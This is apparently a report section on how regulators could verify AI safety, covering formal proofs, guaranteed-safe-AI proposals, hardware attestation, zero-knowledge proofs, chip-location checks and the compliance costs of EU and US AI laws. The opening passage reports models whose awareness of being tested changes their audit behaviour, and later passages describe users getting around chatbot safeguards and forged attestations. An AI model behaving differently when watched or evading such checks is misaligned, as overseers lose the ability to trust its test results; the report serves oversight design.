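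Developers could report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that this awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema criticises the company for saying little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous. A regulator could require safety cases to include that information, along with a comparison between test results and real use like the one OpenAI has begun to track.

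## Mathematical proof and cryptographic attestation

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass millions of tests and still be dangerous in use. Formal verification relies on proof rather than on samples of behaviour. An engineer describes the system in mathematics and writes a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must never do. The engineer then proves that no behaviour the description allows can violate the specification. A computer can check every step of the proof, so a regulator can repeat the check without trusting the proof's author.

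### Proofs about small neural networks

One example is a tiny network that decides when a car should brake. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1, the closing speed *a* and the distance *b*. Its first unit computes 2*a* − *b* and its second computes *b* − *a*, and each unit replaces a negative result with zero. The network subtracts the second result from the first and brakes if the answer is above 0.5.

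The specification requires the car to brake whenever *a* is between 0.8 and 1 and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit's smallest possible result is 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1. The second unit's largest possible result is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which becomes zero. The answer is therefore at least 1, so the car always brakes. This calculation covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance.

Larger networks are much harder to verify because each unit may be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental networks of this size that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

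Researchers have since applied verification tools to image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), but only to narrow questions, such as whether slight alterations to a particular picture can change its label. Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it less accurate. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues trained a network this way on a standard set of small images. For about 35% of the test images, they could prove that no change to the pixels within a set limit would produce a wrong label. The network classified only about 53% of the unaltered images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%.

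A slight change to a picture is easy to define mathematically, but nobody has defined a request for help with a weapon in a way that covers every language, disguise and sequence of harmless-looking questions.

### Proofs about the software around an AI component

The conventional software that limits what an AI component can do is often easier to verify than the component itself. Abeywickrama and colleagues designed a safety controller for their hypothetical robot that inspects nuclear stores. The robot patrols normally unless radiation exceeds a first threshold, in which case the controller slows it down. If radiation exceeds a second threshold, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. While the robot is slowed or stopped, the controller ignores commands from the operator and the navigation system.

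A program called a model checker examines every sequence of events that can occur in a mathematical model of this controller. It can prove that the controller always switches to the right mode, however badly the navigation system behaves. The proof depends on an accurate radiation sensor, and it doesn't show that stopping near a source of radiation is the safest response.

Engineers have verified larger programs too. In 2009, researchers announced a proof of the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, after roughly 20 person-years of work. It had about 8,700 lines of C code. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, that components like seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter, in a US military research programme.

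The developer of a chatbot could use the same approach to prove that all text passes through the filter before reaching the model, including text from web pages that the model retrieves. This would rule out one fault that a configuration change can introduce. Testing would still be needed to check whether the filter recognises dangerous text.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers want to extend proofs from the software surrounding an AI system to the system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof or a numerical limit on the risk, in a form anyone can check. Developers would have to provide such guarantees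 for systems above some level of risk or capability.

They base their argument on the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, they write, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

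For example, the design could be used for an AI controller that chooses how fast to charge a large battery on a power grid. The specification requires the battery's temperature to stay below 50°C. According to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2°C a minute, and a simple backup controller needs one minute to take over and start cooling. The verifier allows the AI's next one-minute action only if the backup could still keep the battery below the limit afterwards. At 45°C, the battery could reach at most 49°C, after rising 2°C during the action and 2°C during the takeover, so the verifier allows the action. At 47°C, it could reach 51°C, so the backup takes over at once.

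This guarantee holds even if nobody understands the AI controller. But if a faulty cooling pump lets the battery warm by 4°C a minute, the temperature could reach 53°C after an action the verifier allowed at 45°C. The proof would still be mathematically correct, because it applies only to a battery that warms by at most 2°C a minute.

### Is the world model the hard part?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody could derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules and nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions. Its example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about the onboard software but none about the landing.

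Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic makes a similar argument about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. To prove that a system's output could not contribute to a biological weapon, researchers would need to predict what an unfamiliar molecule does in the human body. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

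*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from a co-author of the proposal, accepts that every guarantee concerns a model of the world. It argues that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50°C can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. For the battery, engineers could assume a rise of 5°C a minute even if they have never measured more than 2°C. This would slow charging somewhat but leave a margin for faults.

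The reply also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to the backup when measurements contradict the model. A monitor would detect the faulty pump once the battery warmed faster than predicted. Critics had objected that guarantees might hold only for short periods, but according to the reply, a short period can be enough if a safe backup is always within reach, as in the battery example. A guarantee also doesn't always have to promise zero risk. The verifier could instead prove that the chance of overheating is at most 1%.

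These answers are convincing for batteries, railways and factory robots, where engineers know the important variables and have a safe state to return to. They are much less convincing for a chatbot. A verifier that made cautious assumptions about what any reader might do with any answer would have to block nearly everything, and no backup controller can take back instructions that someone has already read. The proposal therefore suits narrow uses of AI better than the general-purpose models that frontier laws cover.

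### What funding has produced

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme and Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, now directs it. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

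In November 2025 the agency cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

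The agency also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, highlights one project from the earlier phase, on pharmaceutical supply chains. The project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. The team is still building and testing its tools with industrial partners, so it has not yet shown AI running a supply chain under a proven guarantee.

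The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Such a firewall could protect a power station from AI-assisted attacks, but it would give a regulator no evidence that a frontier model is safe. The change of direction somewhat supports the critics, although the agency attributes it to faster AI progress rather than a failure of the mathematics.

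### AI and computer-checked mathematics

AI progress has made proofs much easier to find. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and some took up to three days. By late 2026, AI had produced computer-checked proofs of long-standing open problems.

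A regulator could accept a proof about a safety controller even if the proof were millions of lines long, because a small program can check it. AI could also reduce the labor needed for projects like seL4, which took 20 person-years, and this would make verified filters, logs and shutdown controls affordable for more companies.

Mathematicians can state a problem precisely before anyone solves it, and people translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof began. There is no comparably precise statement of "this model will not help anyone make a weapon". Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so people will have to examine those most carefully. For example, if a specification requires only that a chatbot never give a dangerous answer, a chatbot that never answers satisfies it.

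Better provers also can't prove a false claim. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to some unusual wording, no proof exists that it never does so. A more capable AI could at most find that wording, which would help a tester but would not give the developer a guarantee.

### How attestation works

A proof about one version of a system is of little use if the company runs another. Attestation lets a regulator check which version is running. It relies on a secure processor, which is a chip that has a secret signing key its manufacturer can vouch for and an isolated area of memory that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

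When the computer starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different number. The loaded software then calculates the hashes of the model's weights, the filter and its settings. During an audit, it also records the hash of the test code and the test results.

The regulator sends a random number, and the processor signs a statement that contains this number and all the hashes. The random number prevents the developer from submitting an old statement. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hashes with those from the audit. The regulator learns whether the weights are the same as those audited without seeing them.

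Attestation would have exposed the relaxed threshold in the earlier weapons filter example much sooner than the audit did. The hash of the filter's settings would have changed on the first day, and a regulator who requested a statement every hour would have noticed within the hour. This works only if the measured settings include the threshold. If the software reads it from an outside database, the hash may stay the same.

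The method already works with language models. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues ran standard safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, inside a secure environment. Their design hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured how much language models slow down in the secure mode of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest models, because most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the chip.

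### Hidden servers and stolen keys

A signed statement describes only one machine, so a developer could show the regulator 9,000 servers with the audited filter and send some customers to another 1,000 without it. Apple deals with a similar problem in Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs some of its AI features. Apple publishes the hashes of the service's software, and an iPhone sends data only to servers with cryptographic proof that they are running a published version. If a chatbot's app made the same check, every user's device would help detect unaudited servers. Any other software that customers use to reach the model would need the check too.

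The hardware is also vulnerable to anyone who has physical access to it. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to extract signing keys from Intel's secure processors. The attack used those keys to forge attestations, including for Nvidia's AI chips. Secure processors mainly protect a customer's data from other software and from the company that runs the server. A regulator would be relying on them against that same company, which has unlimited physical access to the machines. Cameras, seals and surprise inspections could make tampering harder, but they would bring back some of the human checking that attestation was meant to replace.

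### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights or requiring a secure chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that binds the developer to specific weights without disclosing them. For each answer the regulator selects, the developer then proves that the committed weights produce that answer from the given input.

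The proof is useful because checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer reports this product:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Reported product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The checker picks two random numbers, such as 1 and 2, multiplies the first column of the second matrix by 1 and the second column by 2, and adds across each row. This gives 17 and 23. Multiplying the first matrix by these two numbers gives 1 × 17 + 2 × 23 = 63 and 3 × 17 + 4 × 23 = 143. Multiplying the columns of the reported product by 1 and 2 and adding across each row gives the same results, 19 + 44 = 63 and 43 + 100 = 143. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the last result would have been 145 instead of 143. For matrices with thousands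 of rows, this check takes a tiny fraction of the work of multiplying them. Zero-knowledge systems combine related random checks with cryptography that hides the numbers.

Producing the proof is still slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, hundreds of times longer than the run itself takes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and could be checked within seconds. *zkGPT* (2025) reduced the proving time for GPT-2, a 2019 model with roughly 120 million parameters, to under 25 seconds. Frontier models are much larger than either of these models. Both systems also use rounded whole-number arithmetic in place of the model's original calculations, so the proven answer may differ slightly from the one a normal server gives.

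A regulator could reduce the computing time by asking for proofs for only a random sample of answers. The developer would publish a fingerprint of every answer when it is sent, before knowing which answers the regulator will choose. If 1% of answers secretly came from another model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. At 15 minutes each, 300 proofs would take 75 hours on one machine. This check would miss any answers the developer left out of the published record, unless users compared their own conversations with that record.

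| Method | What it proves | What the regulator must still trust or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Nothing in the mathematical description breaks the specification | Whether the description is accurate and the specification is adequate |
| Attestation | A certain model, filter or test ran on a certain chip | The chip's maker, its physical security, and whether other servers exist |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced a certain answer | Whether the developer committed to the audited model and recorded every answer |

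An attestation or zero-knowledge proof can be valid even if the safeguard it covers works poorly. The filter that blocked only 87% of disguised requests for help with weapons would still produce valid signatures every day. Those signatures would let a regulator rely on the auditor's 87% figure for as long as the filter stayed the same, but someone would still have to decide whether 87% is enough.

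### Does any law accept this evidence?

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois neither require nor exclude formal proofs, attestations or zero-knowledge proofs. A provider in the EU could include a proof about its override controls in its technical documentation, and an auditor in Illinois could use signed records to confirm that a developer kept an approved filter running.

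Since 2011, an industry standard called DO-333 has described how makers of aircraft software can use formal proofs in place of some tests, and the Federal Aviation Administration recognises it. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule for the conventional software around a model, where proofs are already practical.

### Location checks for exported chips

The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, is the closest US lawmakers have come to requiring verification in AI hardware. It is meant to reveal whether advanced AI chips have reached China or other prohibited destinations. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips.

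Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals among the options for that mechanism, so it doesn't have to be built into the chip. Company statements are the weakest option because the regulator has to take the company's word. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so a smuggler could return the chips before the inspectors arrive.

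The location signal is harder to fake. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds of the message comes from at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster. The check would fail if a smuggler extracted the signing key and left a computer in Singapore to answer for the chip. It also would not detect a Chinese company that rents the chip over the internet.

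In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The underlying physics is simple, so the doubts are more likely to concern cost, security and scale.

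The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The text includes the act, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). On 9 December, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that both chambers still had to hold their final votes.

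A chip that can sign a reply about its location can also sign a statement about the software it is running, and Nvidia's data-centre chips already sign such statements. The March version of the bill covers only whether a chip has reached a prohibited destination, so a regulator would learn nothing from it about the model on the chip or the model's safeguards.

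## What compliance costs

Companies object to the cost of almost every proposed check on AI, including location checks for exported chips. Most published cost figures are forecasts, because the EU's duties for high-risk systems and the Illinois audits have not yet begun.

### The 2021 estimate for the EU

Most cost figures quoted for the AI Act come from a report for the European Commission by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They listed the tasks each planned requirement would create and estimated how many hours each task would take, using tables that German government statisticians had developed to measure regulatory burdens. They then checked the results with companies and other experts. Their example was an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop.

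| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total compliance cost is about 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues expected it to be around 36% lower by 2025, because companies would do some of this work without a law and would become faster with practice. That would leave about €18,700, or 11% of the development cost.

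The largest expense, a quality management system, is separate. A company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it, though it could spread most of this over several products. An outside examination of one AI system would add €16,800 to €23,000. Renda and colleagues left out external lawyers and consultants because their fees vary too much between companies. They also warned that examinations could cost much more in the early years, while assessors were still training staff and buying equipment.

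### The dispute over €31 billion

In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the Act, used the Commission's figures to calculate that European businesses would pay €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. It also estimated that a small company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the Commission's study, replied that the €31 billion estimate wrongly applied the cost of high-risk systems to all AI investment. The study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and estimated a total worldwide cost of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion for 2025. CEPS added that the 17% figure applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and it considered the €400,000 figure too high.

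The €400,000 is close to the study's highest estimate of the cost of setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out of the official estimate because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, so including it would be "misleading". That is reasonable for a medical device maker, which must have one by law. A start-up that sells recruitment software probably doesn't have one, so the critics' figure is more accurate for that start-up than for the average company.

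Both disputed figures are still cited. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites the 17% and the €400,000. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, written for the trade group DIGITALEUROPE, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) repeats the largest number. Neither figure gained any support from actual spending in the intervening five years.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a newer estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for products already covered by safety rules. It attributes the estimate to the Commission but does not identify the document it comes from, so this figure also needs caution.

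### Savings from the 2026 amendments

When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, it estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows how it reached the total:

| Change | Estimated saving per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to train staff in AI | Up to €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
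| High-risk duties wait for standards | €68–204 million | Costs would be 34% higher without standards |
| Fewer documents for medium-sized companies | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
| No registration of exempt systems | €148,500 | 1,485 companies save €100 each |
| Central supervision of some systems | €3.7 million | The EU needs 62 fewer officials in total |

Staff training accounts for between half and three-quarters of the total, but it has little to do with verifying that a system is safe. The €1,000 per company is also a rough guess, and the Commission acknowledges that training costs are hard to estimate.

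The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had pledged to prepare early for the Act. A fifth expected their costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is about 57%, and the saving would be €113 million to €340 million. The Commission may therefore have underestimated the cost of missing standards, but both averages are based on companies' expectations rather than their accounts.

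This saving also depends on the standards being ready by December 2027, because the final law sets fixed dates. The Commission had proposed waiting for the standards.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, points out that the Commission did not do a separate impact assessment and conceded that some of its original cost estimates might be too low. The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. The figures partly support that view, because apart from the delay, the measures in the table that concern high-risk systems save companies less than €3 million a year.

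### Fees and audits in other fields

The official fee for reviewing a medical device can be a tiny part of what a company spends to meet the regulator's requirements. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA charged $24,335 to review a standard 510(k) application and $540,783 for premarket approval, and small businesses paid about a quarter of those amounts. In a 2010 survey of more than 200 medical technology companies, led by Josh Makower of Stanford University, companies reported spending an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) device to market, including $24 million on activities linked to the FDA. These figures may overstate the cost of compliance, because companies that want lighter rules have a reason to report high costs, and some of the FDA-linked activities, such as clinical tests, would be sensible without a regulator.

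The closest European precedent for yearly audits of AI developers is the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. In its 2020 impact assessment for the law, the European Commission expected an audit to cost between €55,000 and €545,000. The Commission also charges these platforms a supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. An audit of a frontier developer could cost more, because few people are qualified to do it and the auditor may need to test models as well as read records.

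### Delay

The EU's medical device rules show what can happen when a law requires outside assessment before there are enough assessors. Manufacturers needed new certificates from these assessors, called notified bodies, by May 2024. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on a device's risk, because it feared that hospitals would lose devices they needed.

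Many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete documents, so the notified bodies were only partly responsible for the queue. But Renda and colleagues found in 2021 that bodies equipped to assess AI were in "extremely short supply", and that most did not examine software closely even in medical devices. AI products that need a notified body could therefore face a similar queue in 2028.

### Duplicate rules and trade secrets

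Medical device makers may also have to prove similar things twice. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that the Act's requirements add to existing device rules instead of replacing them. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the 2026 amendments exempted only machinery from this overlap.

Much of the duplication could be paperwork, such as two risk management files for one AI tool that reads X-rays. The amended law, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, offers a partial remedy by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which of the Act's duties it will limit for products whose own laws give equal or better protection. According to Niestadt, European doctors' representatives have warned that changes to medical device law could also make the Act's safeguards inapplicable. The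 Commission will have to compare the rules one by one, because two files with similar titles may cover different risks.

Duplication is a smaller problem under the American frontier AI laws because Illinois and New York copied much of California's law. A developer can write one framework for all three states and meet the shortest reporting deadline in each.

None of these estimates includes the cost of exposing trade secrets. The loss could be large if an auditor leaked a training method that gave a developer its advantage over competitors. Illinois reduces this risk by letting developers keep sensitive documents on their own premises, which adds the modest cost of a secure room and staff to supervise it.

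### What the regulator spends

The best official guide to the cost of supervising frontier developers in the United States is a January 2026 review of a proposed California ballot measure by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The measure would create a state AI safety commission to certify companies' safety plans every year, investigate them and sometimes delay more capable systems. The office expected this to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year.

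Companies would pay most of this through fees and a yearly charge of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. At the maximum rate, raising $30 million would require $6 billion in California revenue, so most of the money would have to come from the largest companies. The office added that companies might change where they invest, which could affect tax revenue, but it did not estimate by how much.

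An official analysis from January 2026, available through GovBuddy, covers an earlier version of SB 813, California's law on expert auditors. It listed the cost to the state's justice department as unknown and estimated only that a day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time. TechNet, a trade group, objected in the same analysis that the bill would introduce "uncertainty into a still-nascent industry", but gave no cost figure.

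The European Commission estimated that its AI Office would need about 55 people to supervise at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models and up to 100 more inside large platforms. These staff would cost €3.3 million a year if each cost €60,000, the figure the Commission assumed for national officials. Frontier developers pay experienced engineers several times that, so the budget may be too low to recruit people who can check the developers' work.

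### A budget for a 20-person company

Suppose a company with 20 employees and €3 million in annual revenue sells one product, software that ranks job applicants. The company has no quality management system and meets none of the requirements yet. The budget below uses the 2021 prices, not adjusted for inflation, and adds an assumed amount for lawyers and consultants.

| Item | First year | Each later year |
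|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the system | €29,000 | €29,000 |
| Quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | €71,000 |
| Lawyers and consultants (assumed) | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| Total | €252,000–389,000 | €110,000 |
| Share of revenue | 8–13% | 3.7% |

The quality management system accounts for at least three-quarters of the first year's cost. If the company already had one, it would need only €59,000, or 2% of revenue. The Commission's 2025 proposal would let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified system, which had been available only to those with fewer than ten employees. Simplifying the system could therefore help this company more than cutting any other item in the budget, provided the simpler system still requires it to test the software properly.

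The consultancy Intellera (2022), which studied small companies' costs, warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple them. This budget supports that concern more strongly for a young company with one product than for a company that can divide the fixed cost among five products.

The fines are low for such a company. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) gives the maximum for breaking the high-risk requirements as €15 million. For large companies, the limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small ones it is whichever is lower. For this company, the limit is €90,000, which is less than a year of compliance costs. A company that considered only the fine might ignore the law. An order to withdraw the software is a stronger threat, because the company would lose all its revenue.

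Recruitment software does not need a notified body. If the company sold a biometric system that needed one, the examination might add only €20,000. But a one-year wait would cost about €1.4 million in salaries, at €6,000 per employee per month, unless the company had something else to sell. The delay could therefore cost several times as much as all the other items together.

### A budget for a frontier developer

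The second example is a developer that has just passed $500 million in annual revenue and sells its models in both the United States and the EU. No official budget exists for such a company, so the staffing numbers are assumptions, with each employee costing $500,000 a year.

| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-time engineering, such as logs and shutdown controls | 10 employees | $5.0 million |
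| Repeated safety testing | 10 employees and $2 million of computing | $7.0 million |
| Frameworks, reports and state filings | 6 employees | $3.0 million |
| Illinois audit | 8 auditors for 4 months at $60,000 a month each | $1.9 million |
| Helping the auditors | 4 employees for 4 months | $0.7 million |
| Outside lawyers | Fixed amount | $1.0 million |
| Total | | $18.6 million |

The total cost is 3.7% of revenue, falling to 2.7% in later years once the one-time engineering is done. Much of this cost is not due to the laws, because the major developers tested their models and published frameworks before any statute required it. If the company would have done all the testing and engineering anyway, the laws add $6.6 million, or 1.3% of revenue.

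An earlier paper, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), produced a much lower estimate. It assumed that the provider of a general-purpose model would need five people for three months to comply with a draft of the Act, which would cost about $0.6 million at the salaries used here. The paper warned that it had little data and no technical standards to work from. Companies now face more duties than that draft contained, but the gap between the estimates also shows how much any such estimate depends on the number of people assumed.

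Delay could again be the largest cost. If a new model would raise the developer's revenue by 20%, a 30-day government review would cost the developer about $8 million in lost sales, four times as much as the audit.

The maximum fines vary much more than the duties do:

| Rule | Maximum | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% |
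| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.6% |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | €15 million (about $17 million) | 3.4% |
| Proposed California commission | 20% of California revenue; $15 million if California provides 15% of sales | 3% |

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists failure to obtain an audit among the violations that Illinois can punish. On the assumptions above, the first such fine would be about half the price of the skipped audit. If the audit cost no more than the roughly $600,000 the Commission expected for a large online platform, the fine would exceed it. Illinois also charges $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, or only $365,000 a year. For the largest developers, lawsuits, lost customers and public criticism are probably stronger incentives than any of the state fines.

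### Do these rules protect large companies?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it entrenches the largest companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. The arithmetic supports this. A developer with $10 billion in revenue and the same $18.6 million budget would spend 0.2% of its revenue, compared with 3.7% for a developer that has just reached $500 million. The larger developer would have more models to test, but it is unlikely to have 20 times as many.

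The American frontier laws limit the burden on smaller developers mainly through their thresholds. A start-up with $50 million in revenue does not have to produce a framework or undergo an audit. But a developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million takes on the full set of duties at once. Legislators could ease this jump by phasing in the audit, for example by making the first one smaller.

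The argument is stronger against the EU's high-risk rules, which have no revenue threshold. The 20-person company gets lower fines and may get simpler paperwork, but it must still meet the main requirements. But Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act's costs fall heavily on American companies because they are the leading suppliers of AI in Europe. If so, some of the burden falls on the companies that the rules supposedly protect.

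Companies of every size would benefit if states accepted one another's audits. If California and New York also required a yearly audit, three separate audits would cost the developer in the example $5.7 million, and a single audit accepted by all three states would save $3.8 million of that. The UN agreement on vehicle approvals already works this way, but there is a risk that companies will choose the most lenient authority. States could reduce that risk by agreeing on the minimum access auditors must get and by repeating a sample of one another's checks.

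### Paying for documents instead of safety

A company can also spend a great deal on compliance without making its product much safer. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain why this may be profitable. In the model, a vendor selling an AI system decides how much to spend on documents and access that let others check the system, and separately how much to spend on preventing harm. It can sell the system only if the documents meet a minimum standard. The customer can monitor the system, but has less reason to do so if changing vendors is expensive.

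In the model, the vendor does only enough to meet the minimum standard for documents, because additional evidence costs money and makes penalties more likely. The vendor reduces harm only until the next improvement would cost more than the penalties it would prevent.

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. The minimum documents give the regulator an 18% chance of obtaining usable evidence. The penalty and the cost of improvements are set so that a vendor facing only this risk cuts the chance of harm by 18 percentage points. Some monitoring by the customer changes the result slightly:

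| Situation | Reduction in harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Changing vendors is expensive, no independent audit | 23 points | 37% |
| Changing vendors is easier, no independent audit | 33 points | 27% |
| Changing vendors is easier, strong independent audit | 60 points | 0% |

The documents are equally good in all three cases, so a regulator who read only those could not tell the cases apart. In the example, the audit needs to add 0.42 of pressure to the existing 0.18 to reach 0.60, and it then works even if changing vendors is very expensive. Burnat and Davidson also find that incident reports and liability for actual harm would push the vendor in the same direction.

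The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that a vendor cares only about sales and penalties. It leaves out competition and reputation, which restrain some real companies. But its main prediction fits the Gujarat trial, where factories reduced their pollution after the researchers made the audits more honest. Burnat and Davidson caution that an auditor who depends on the vendor adds little pressure. An expensive audit of that kind could be the worst option, because the company would pay for it without any benefit to the public.

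### Which benefits anyone has measured

The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* says that most studies of AI regulation concentrate on compliance costs, and that considering only those costs misses effects on consumers' trust, prices and small companies. The Commission's 2025 document has the same imbalance. It calculates the saving from fewer registrations to the nearest €100, but describes the discrimination and injuries that the Act might prevent, and the effect of delaying that protection, without quantifying them.

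Most of the measured benefits, such as the lower pollution in Gujarat and the vehicle recalls that followed crash reports to NHTSA, come from older forms of checking. The evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls of AI medical devices is weaker. No comparable measurement exists for the EU's high-risk rules or the American frontier laws.

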